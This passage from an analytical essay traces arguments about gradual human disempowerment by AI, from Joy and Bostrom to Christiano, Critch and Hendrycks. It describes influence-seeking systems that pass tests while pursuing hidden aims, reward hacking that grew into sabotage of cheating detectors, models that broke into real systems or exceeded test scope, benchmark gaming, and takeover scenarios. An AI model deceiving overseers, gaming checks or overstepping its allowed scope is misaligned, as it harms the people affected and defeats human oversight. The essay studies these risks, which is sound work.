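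Earlier writers had described both outcomes. Butler and Winner had written about dependence that prevents people from turning back, Theobald about the few in control, and Arendt about a ruler who needs no supporters. The passage also does not explain why an elite would stay united, or what would happen if rival elites each had their own machines.

Joy (2000) reproduced the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and one of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where the author's name appears only on the next page. He called the author's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to confront the reasoning.

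Most of Joy's essay is about other dangers, which come from things that copy themselves: engineered germs, microscopic machines and robots. An attacker might release any of these on purpose, or a laboratory might release them by accident. Misuse and accident are the two categories of risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe later found too narrow. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that people should give up some lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He observed that commercial competition was driving the research, and he feared an arms race. But he did not connect that competition with the elite that no longer needs anyone else, and he gave no account of a slow loss of influence beyond the passages he quoted.

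The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, whereas writers on gradual disempowerment regard getting used to the changes as part of the danger. Other people told Joy that his worries were not new, because experts had already written about them. He fairly replied that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act, but in doing so he conceded that the worries were old.

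### Companies that compete without people

Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who did make competition among machines central. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had argued that societies that embrace automation would outgrow those that refuse it, so the competitors were still groups of people. In 1991, according to Ars Electronica, an arts festival in Austria, he outlined a society that would work very nicely without humans. In *Robot* (1999), the book that Joy quoted, robotic industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push prices so high that humans can no longer afford to live.

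Suppose a family rents a field for 1,000 dollars a year and lives on what it grows there. A robot company could earn 50,000 dollars a year by covering the field with solar panels, so it offers the landlord 10,000, and the landlord accepts. The company has nothing against the family and probably does not know the family exists. If every field, mine and river is rented to robot companies in this way, a family with only its labour to sell has nowhere to live.

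Moravec supported the argument with a biological example. He wrote that northern mammals eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of the isthmus of Panama joining the Americas. Palaeontologists now say that many of South America's marsupial-like predators had disappeared before their northern counterparts arrived in large numbers, and that opossums and armadillos spread north. Moravec's argument about prices does not depend on the example, but the example makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

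Moravec also thought people would have some time, because governments can tax. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he proposed taxing corporations and paying everybody social security for life, so that retirement could begin at birth. *Wired* compared people in this future to slave owners whose servants never complain. This reverses Wiener's picture, in which the free worker competes with the slaves, and the reversal depends entirely on the tax. A 1999 review of *Robot* in *The Futurist* reported a less cheerful possibility, that people would end up like animals in a nature preserve.

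The tax requires a government willing and able to collect it. According to Joy, Moravec thought the main human job of the twenty-first century would be to ensure the robot industries' continued cooperation, through laws requiring them to be "nice". Machine aims matter here because such laws would be unnecessary if robot companies could be relied on to behave. But Moravec did not ask why the legislature would keep taking the voters' side when all its revenue came from robot companies and none from voters' work.

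A more basic objection to the argument about prices is that if the family in the example had owned the field, it would have been ten times better off than its landlord was before. Competition among machines ruins people who have only their labour to sell, but under secure property rights, a population that owned land and shares could do very well out of it.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) gives reasons to doubt that ownership would be enough. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had circulated a draft in May 2001. The paper considers a world that ends gradually rather than in a sudden catastrophe, "not with a bang but a whimper", a phrase from T. S. Eliot that Christiano also used in 2019. The competitors in its scenarios are mostly uploads, which are human minds run as software after a detailed brain scan.

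In the first scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their thinking. An upload sees no reason to know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module, and later no reason to manage its own life when an executive module does that better. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose ground to the rest. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, the minds stay conscious, but competition leaves them time only for dull work.

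Bostrom's reason for taking this seriously is partly arithmetical. Income per head rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. For two centuries it has, because people reproduce slowly and often want few children. Software has neither limit. Suppose that output doubles every year and that the number of uploads doubles every week. After ten weeks output has grown by a factor of 2<sup>10/52</sup>, or about 1.14, while the population has grown by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Income per head is then

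1.14 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.0011

of what it was, roughly a thousandth. Settling other planets would not help for long. Even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only as fast as some power of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially.

Wiener had explained how a machine might come to have the wrong purpose, and Bostrom added an account of how such a purpose might spread even if nobody had put it into a machine. In his argument, some minds care about friendship and music, and others care only about making more copies of themselves. The second group may start as a small minority, but after enough rounds of copying it holds most of the resources. A society that programmed every mind well at the beginning would still have to stop minds of the second kind from arising later, through learning or new combinations of modules. Bostrom doubted that it could do so without forbidding nearly all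 change.

He considered the hope that music, play and consciousness would survive because they advertise fitness, as a peacock's tail does. He thought this was possible but couldn't be relied on, because minds that copy themselves have no mates to attract, and a mind could show its fitness with less effort by letting an auditor inspect it directly than by composing a symphony.

Bostrom distinguished two ways that people who value more than growth, whom he called eudaemonic agents, might lose out. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in the same numbers with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. If everybody respected property rights, the owners of the field would at worst face the second outcome. But Bostrom expected more efficient agents to exploit any weakness in enforcement, by open robbery or by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. He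 gave two further reasons not to rely on the market. Owners' values might drift over generations, and although millions might want people like themselves to exist in the distant future, each would leave somebody else to pay for it.

Bostrom's argument comes closest to the later gradual disempowerment argument when he discusses influence over governments. The richer party gains political power and uses it to remove the poorer party's protections. Bostrom gave this point only one clause and did not ask why governments had protected the poorer party before.

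He also touched on leverage in a digression about war. If rival coalitions of agents fought over resources, each would want allies, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the side that eventually won. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently, in which case the winners would have to keep the bargain even after they no longer needed their allies. This offers an answer to the question Butler left open, of what protects people once they are no longer needed, but it depends on permanently binding promises, which no government or company has ever been able to make.

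For the general problem, Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind we value. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, and if it foresaw this, it might abandon the policy in advance. Dafoe gave a similar account of competition among states a decade later. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could succeed, meaning a world order with one decision-maker at the top and no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance, but he admitted that it could also be a permanent tyranny.

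Bostrom saw no strong reason to think his scenarios were the default course, or to think they were not. He wrote to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. His concern also differed from loss of control. By his standard, it would not have been a catastrophe if conscious, happy machines had replaced biological humans, even though humans would have lost all influence.

### Who had which part

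None of these writers combined machine aims, machine competitors and people no longer being needed into a single mechanism. Bostrom came closest to linking competition and aims, because in his account competition produces the aims. Moravec described machine competitors and people whose work nobody needs, and had some worry about machines' aims, but he treated the government as a referee outside the process. Arendt had explained in 1970 how a government could stop needing the public, but neither Moravec nor Bostrom used her argument.

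| Writer | Competition among machines | Machine aims | People no longer needed | Step left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1948 to 1960 | No, industrialists compete | Yes | Yes, as workers | Who could correct the machines after workers had lost their bargaining power |
| Turing, 1951 | No | Barely: machines take control | No | What the machines would want |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 | No | No | Yes, as workers | Why a government would keep paying people it did not need |
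| Arendt, 1969 to 1970 | No | No | Yes, as soldiers and police | Who would do the country's work |
| Leontief, 1979 to 1983 | No | No | Yes, as workers | What would happen to workers' political influence |
| Moravec, 1988 to 1999 | Yes, by 1999 | In part: laws must make robot companies "nice" | Yes, as workers | Why the government would stay on the public's side |
| Kaczynski, 1995 | No | No | Yes, by an elite | What rivalry between elites would do |
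| Joy, 2000 | Only in quoting Moravec | No | Only in quotation | How the passages he quoted fit together |
| Bostrom, 2001 to 2004 | Yes | Yes, through selection | Only in a digression on alliances | Why governments had protected people before |

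## 2019: Christiano's "going out with a whimper"

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. He borrowed the same line of Eliot's as Bostrom, but for something much nearer than Bostrom's scenarios of uploads in a remote economy. Christiano thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. The post describes what he expected instead if people failed at "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

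"What failure looks like" has two parts, which readers often treat as one. Only Part I, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", resembles gradual disempowerment. In it, people slowly lose the ability to steer society while most things still look fine. In Part II, which he called "going out with a bang", AI systems seek influence, and the result is a sudden breakdown.

Near the top of the post, Christiano wrote in brackets, "None of the concerns in this post are novel." Much of Part I supports this, since Ellul had already described technicians, and Wiener government bureaus, that pursued stand-ins for what people wanted. Christiano's contribution, if any, is how he connected such worries.

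### Getting what can be measured

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever changes his vote. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The friend can't do this by trial and error, because there is no result to measure after each attempt, so somebody has to understand the question.

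Christiano gives other such pairs. Police can reduce reported crime or actually prevent crime, a government can raise reported life satisfaction or help people live well, and an investor can grow richer on paper or gain more control over resources. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and he expected machine learning to widen the difference by letting people search through far more strategies.

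In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this worse. He argued that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to trying many things and doing more of what works, but agreed that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. Part I is therefore a forecast about one way of building AI, and it would no longer apply if developers found another. They had not done so by September 2026, when Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can.

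### How much harm a bad measure does

Christiano gave no numbers, but a small calculation shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a police force tries 100 strategies and scores each by how far reported crime falls. Part of the score, *T*, is true benefit, meaning crime that the strategy prevents. The rest, *G*, is gaming, such as making burglaries tedious to report. Let *T* and *G* be independent across strategies and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Strategies then differ more in how much they lower reported crime through gaming than in how much crime they prevent.

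The variance of the score is 1² + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of

2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6.

True benefit accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores, so on average it makes up one fifth of any given score. The winning strategy has a *T* of about 1.1 and a *G* of about 4.5.

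Now suppose the force buys a machine that can try 10,000 strategies. The best of these lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean and scores about 8.6, of which 1.7 is true benefit and 6.9 is gaming. The extra searching adds four times as much gaming as benefit. If the force could judge strategies by *T* alone, the best of 10,000 would prevent 3.9 units of crime.

But 1.7 is still more than 1.1, so the city is safer than before. A proxy can diverge widely from what people want without making them worse off. This result depends partly on the normal distributions. If gaming sometimes took far more extreme values than true benefit, the top-scoring strategy might owe almost all of its score to gaming, but its true benefit would still only fall towards that of an average strategy.

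The search can do harm only if gaming reduces welfare. Suppose each unit of gaming destroys half a unit of welfare, because victims who give up on reporting a burglary get no help. Net welfare is then *T* − *G*/2.

| Strategies tried | Best score | True benefit *T* | Gaming *G* | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | −1.7 |

On this assumption, the more powerful search leaves the city worse off, and the force would have done better to pick a strategy at random, which would have no net effect on average. The winning strategy contains four units of gaming for every unit of benefit, so more searching still helps if each unit of gaming does less than a quarter of a unit of harm.

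Christiano does not state this premise separately, but his examples imply it. In them, police forces end up hiding their failures and coercing citizens, and companies end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. These outcomes clearly do more harm than a misleading statistic. He does not try to settle the empirical question of whether, in most institutions, the harm would outweigh the real benefits of better optimisation.

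### Why people would not repair the measure

The calculation also assumes that the measure stays fixed, but real people would revise it. The United States, for example, has surveyed households about crime since the early 1970s, partly to count offences that victims never report to the police. Christiano accepts that for a while people will notice such problems, improve their proxies and forbid the worst abuses. His argument depends on these repairs eventually failing, and he gives a reason why they would.

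As the systems that run society become more complex, people can no longer tell unaided whether a repair has succeeded, so they hand the task to AI systems that learn by trial and error. But those systems also need a measure of success, so they pursue a proxy for good repair, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, millions of systems also oppose large attempts at reform, because reform would set back the simple goals they pursue.

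Ellul had already said that devices for managing other devices would only be more technique. Christiano improved on this by explaining that the second layer fails because people can check it only with a measure open to the same fault. This explanation seems to be the most valuable step in Part I.

Commenters also challenged this step the most. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought people might use AI to improve their own reasoning, which could then keep up with the growing complexity. Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would undo much of the existing damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper six years later, suggested that human values might themselves be complex combinations of things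 that are easy to measure, so that good enough proxies could represent them. These replies show only that repair could succeed. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and Part I described what he thought would happen if they didn't.

He also explained why a worried public would not stop the process. Some states might, but they would fall behind economically and militarily, which is the mechanism Dafoe described. Elsewhere, many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but their reform movements would be poorly directed. Educated opinion would be divided, because people would be getting richer for a while and what was happening would look like ordinary corporate lobbying. There might never be a time when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

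Christiano's example of investors adds to Bostrom's reasons for doubting that ownership would protect people. In Part I, the law doesn't change and the investors keep their shares, but when they try to use their profits to affect the world, advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. A woman who gave a million dollars to clean up a river and received convincing fake photographs of the result would still have her property rights, but she would have had no influence over the river.

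Part I says little about why people had influence before. Christiano attributes that influence to people thinking and talking about the future they want, and says they lose it when their reasoning can no longer compete with manipulation that improves by trial and error. He leaves out the loss of leverage that Wiener had described for workers and Arendt for soldiers, which happens when employers or governments stop needing people. A railway union whose members cannot follow the company's software can still stop the trains, as long as the trains need drivers. To make the union powerless, Christiano would have to add that its members could never work out when to strike, or that the company had automated their jobs.

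Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who comments on AI, wondered in the same discussion whether Part I described a future catastrophe or current events. Heystee made a similar complaint about warnings of superintelligence. The police example suggests how both descriptions could be right. A force that tries 100 strategies already gets four times as much gaming as benefit, and a better search increases both in the same proportion. People who tolerate the present amount of gaming might not tolerate much more, though the calculation doesn't show where their limit is.

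### Aims that nobody put in

Part II starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training generates an enormous number of candidate policies, or rules for turning observations into actions, and keeps modifying those that perform well. Christiano asks what would happen if some of these policies tended to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do.

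A company might test two AI systems for running a warehouse. One aims to fill orders correctly. The other aims to control as much as it can, but it models the world well enough to predict that the company will give a bigger job to whichever system fills orders best, so it fills them correctly too. The company finds no difference between their records and may well install the second system in forty warehouses.

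Christiano said he did not know how often training would come across an influence-seeking policy. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for many goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training proceeds by small changes, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Kulveit added that influence-seeking might use more computation than straightforward behaviour, so developers who tried to save computation would tend to weed it out. Christiano still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

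This danger differs from the one Wiener warned of in 1960, a badly stated purpose. A commenter, John Maxwell, raised a case closer to Wiener's, in which a simulated racing boat collected power-ups instead of finishing the race because its reward did not match what its designers wanted. If performing well is such a good way to gain influence, Maxwell asked, why did the boat not finish the race properly to fool its designers? Christiano answered that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises through selection during training, rather than about people specifying a goal that influence happens to serve. A better reward might have fixed the boat's problem, but in the warehouse the company's purpose is already stated perfectly well, and the wrong system meets it.

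Bostrom had already described selection that favours minds that seek growth, but his minds spread by copying themselves. Christiano's influence-seekers spread because developers and customers choose them. They are closer to Butler's watches and clocks, which survive by being useful to people, except that the influence-seekers are useful only temporarily. None of the older writers discussed above described a machine that passes its makers' tests in order to serve some other aim. That idea emerged between 2004 and 2019, and Christiano did not claim it as his own. He called Part II an instance of "optimization daemons", a term other researchers already knew.

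Removing such systems would be difficult. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano compared attempts to suppress these systems to immune systems, and argued that they work only while the suppressor knows more than what it is trying to suppress. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the suppression has to be automated too, and the systems that do it may develop the same fault. It doesn't much matter whether this happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Researchers have since run experiments in the latter setting.

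At first the influence-seekers would provide good services and sensible advice. Occasional failures would be alarming, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. If people dealt with small failures efficiently, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into acting. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, many systems would fail together, and people would depend on them too heavily to recover. Christiano also imagined a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

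The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the systems would turn on people in this way. He argued that those with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world's leaders could already do irreparable damage if they all launched coups on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power without a strong agreement to do so. Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was so vague. It left unclear whether a failure would be beyond recovery only if AI systems controlled the armed forces.

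### Shulman on robot armies

Shulman had argued in a comment soon after the post appeared that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. By that stage, he wrote, every effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome. As evidence that readers had missed this, he quoted a *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews, who took the first scenario to mean that humans would become irrelevant but not necessarily extinct.

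Christiano largely agreed about Part II. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he admitted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He resisted the point for Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, such as by training them to do only things that would look acceptable on video, but that society could still go badly wrong while the videos looked fine. Shulman reminded him of his own earlier description of how an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he expected people to prevent failures that crude for quite a long time, even in the cases where they failed.

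He then conceded, more importantly for gradual disempowerment, that Part I was "misleading" about time, because it described the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, and to an onlooker that period might be short. He expected a robot takeover afterwards, perhaps within about a year. Shulman thought the intermediate state was unstable in any case, because people would either keep the power to reverse the damage and use it, or go on to lose nearly everything. He did allow for a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remains under human control.

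So Christiano thought the whimper would probably lead to a more abrupt catastrophe. An account in which people lose influence slowly and permanently, with no seizure of power at the end, has to explain who commands the armed forces throughout. Shulman's robot soldiers, unlike Arendt's, do not need a person to give the orders.

Christiano's recent forecasts are even further from a slow decline. In his statement of September 2026, he estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, stressing that these were subjective beliefs. He worried most that AI systems would soon automate AI research and set off a very rapid increase in capability. Two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than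 to 1 per cent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. These forecasts don't refute Part I, but on such a timetable proxies would have little time to drift before a faster process overtook them.

### Evidence from trained models

Part II rested almost entirely on reasoning when Christiano wrote it. Researchers have since seen unintended tendencies appear in training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had given a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the testing software records a pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on real programming tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways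 they had not trained. When they asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of trials.

This supports one step of Part II, since rewarding one thing produced a broader tendency that nobody had asked for. But the researchers had supplied the documents and picked tasks with known loopholes, so we can infer little from the result about how often ordinary training produces such a tendency. They also found a fairly easy remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

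Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An agent that believes it is attacking a practice target may have no aim beyond the one its testers gave it. Anthropic at first took roughly this view in a letter to Congress, attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to criticism by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

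The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access deliberately, so a configuration error cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is a high rate, but if the model overstepped in order to get the data, its behaviour was closer to the gaming in the police example than to the warehouse system that fills orders for the sake of a bigger job. Christiano had warned that there was no clear line between a system that games its proxy and one that is not pursuing the proxy at all.

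In 2026, Christiano wrote that training agents to get reward could lead them to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward, and that the recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. Here agents seek power as a means to a goal, an explanation he had played down in his answer to Maxwell, although the goal is still one that nobody specified.

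Tests for such goals have the problem that Christiano described in 2019. AI companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Like the police force's score, a benchmark score is then the sum of *T* and *G*, and outsiders see only the total.

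Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to get round this by combining several kinds of evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still considered it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. It based this judgement on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training its current models had received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

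Combining weaker arguments is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one misaligned model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if the same trick defeats both, they will still miss one in ten. A model that could tell when it was being tested would have such a trick, and Anthropic says in its report's limitations that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

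METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess, in agreement with the report, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

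Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though they say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Their reasons for reassurance apply to the models of July 2026. A system of the kind Christiano described would also have looked harmless while it was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

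## 2021 to 2026: competition among AI-run firms and agents

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy that grows without serving anybody, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods only for one another. He doubted that such a loop would form except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people and later ones exist to supply those companies.

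Five years later Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that ordinary competition could produce the loop. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web", a set of automated companies that supply one another and no longer need human workers or customers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story in a survey of the ways AI could harm whole societies. In Part II of Christiano's post, the trouble starts with AI systems seeking influence that nobody asked them to seek, whereas in the production web it starts with competition between companies, and each company's software may be doing roughly what its managers bought it to do.

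### The production web, step by step

The story begins with software that advises managers. The managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and other versions of the software soon replace engineers and some chief executives. In the 2023 account, most people gain for some years. Goods get cheaper, dismissed workers receive generous severance pay, and average quality of life improves in almost every country. Companies that insist on human staff cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

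So far this argument extends Wiener's valve factory example to managers. The more distinctive claim is that automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can agree terms faster. Suppose an order for a house passes through ten firms, each of which takes a day if a person has to approve the order and a minute if nobody does. When people run all ten, the first firm to automate cuts the total time from ten days to about nine. When nine have automated, the last firm causes almost all the delay, and automating it cuts the total from about a day to ten minutes. The pressure on the remaining human-run firms therefore grows as others automate. Moravec's robot industries priced people out of land, but Critch's companies also have a reason to stop doing business with people.

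The automated companies form a closed loop once they can supply everything they need. Critch and Russell list materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. After that, the companies don't need to protect people in order to keep producing or consuming. They keep pursuing the mixture of profit, size, market share and status that they learned by imitating human business leaders, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time the boards are certain, people depend too heavily on the facilities to shut them down.

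Critch told the story several times with different details but the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers do in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, shutting down one automated company would leave a gap for another to fill.

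The versions end alike because Critch wrote them that way. In a review below the post, a reader found the assumption of efficiency unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object to what they are offered. A water company with a legal monopoly, for example, can be slow to answer letters without losing customers to a rival.

### Why owners would let go

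Christiano told Critch that the main mystery of the story was why shareholders would end up without air to breathe when they own the companies. Critch answered by describing a board that regularly checks whether its automated chief executive is still doing what the directors want. The checks slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the directors want. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on checks, but a board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

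Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is clearly misaligned. If so, the production web results from developers failing to solve the problem he was already working on, and solving it would remove most of the danger. Critch thought alignment came in degrees and that companies would trade some of it away for speed, no matter how good the available methods were.

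They also disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. Christiano imagined an economy in which people on average save 99 per cent of their income, while one person saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's wealth has grown by a factor of

10,000<sup>95/99</sup> ≈ 6,900,

which leaves about 69 per cent of the original share. (Christiano estimated a loss of about half.) On these figures, owners who spend something on human purposes lose ground very slowly, and keeping people alive and comfortable might cost a rich economy much less than 4 per cent of its income.

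Critch replied that owners would copy whatever worked. If a faction in one country put efficiency above everything else and its companies pulled ahead, a rival country would adopt the same methods to keep up, and each step might be too small to prompt negotiations. The saver in Christiano's example keeps most of her share only if she can go on managing her own money.

Shulman thought governments would intervene before that happened. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together accounted for more than two-fifths of the world economy, and that such powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons far less serious than extinction. He argued that these governments would learn of the danger if their AI advisers were honest, and that the governments were few enough to strike a bargain. Critch's personal guess was nevertheless that a race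 of this kind had at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in human extinction this century, against about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system.

Shulman's reply works better against Critch's ending than against gradual disempowerment. An honest adviser can easily warn that everyone is about to suffocate, but it is harder to say when a government should end a profitable arrangement because its well-fed citizens have slightly less influence than they had last year.

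### Selection among AI systems

Critch argued that competition pushes people out of companies. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought it would also shape what AI systems are like. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software.

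Hendrycks argued that this kind of selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he meant behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. A tendency towards self-preservation could arise in a similar way, because a company will more often switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one so entangled in its operations that doing so would be a nuisance.

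Developers copy, edit and withdraw AI systems, and this affects each of the three conditions.

AI models vary because companies sell different ones and customers adapt them, but copies of one model differ only in the instructions, tools and memories that users give them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich add that new versions may come from large, deliberate redesigns and from borrowing from rivals. In the standard cases of natural selection, by contrast, changes are small and undirected, and organisms inherit them from their parents.

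Inheritance is easier to establish. Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. Developers produce that resemblance even when they train a model from scratch, because they reuse designs and training data that worked. But the ease of copying also helps the developer. Unlike a farmer dealing with rats, a company that finds a fault in one copy can correct or withdraw all the copies it hosts.

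AI systems also differ in how fast they spread, but Lewontin's conditions don't specify which traits make a system successful. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with dogs. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so selection under the same three conditions has produced obedience. Domestication means only that someone else decides which animals reproduce, and it doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders have bred dogs to fight. In Boudry and Friederich's view, Hendrycks establishes that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, which has no breeder. They agree with him that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources.

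This objection seems right but incomplete. The three conditions ensure that some trait will spread, but that trait need not be selfishness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and predicts the opposite of selfishness, because people select AI for usefulness and so produce systems that slavishly please their users. Hendrycks had already listed flattery among the traits that might spread. A system that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, and people who cannot tell them apart will select both.

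A small calculation shows how much depends on the breeder's eyesight. Suppose one AI agent in a hundred cuts corners, and because its results look better, customers make 10 per cent more copies of it each month than of an honest agent. The ratio of corner-cutters to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 a month, so the two are equally common after about four years. Now suppose inspectors find and withdraw a fraction *d* of the corner-cutters every month. The ratio then changes by a factor of

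1.1 × (1 − *d*),

which is less than 1 whenever *d* is above about 9 per cent. Fairly poor inspection would be enough to breed the trait out. But if some corner-cutters misbehave only in situations that inspectors seldom test, and inspectors catch only 5 per cent of them a month, the factor is 1.045 and those agents spread.

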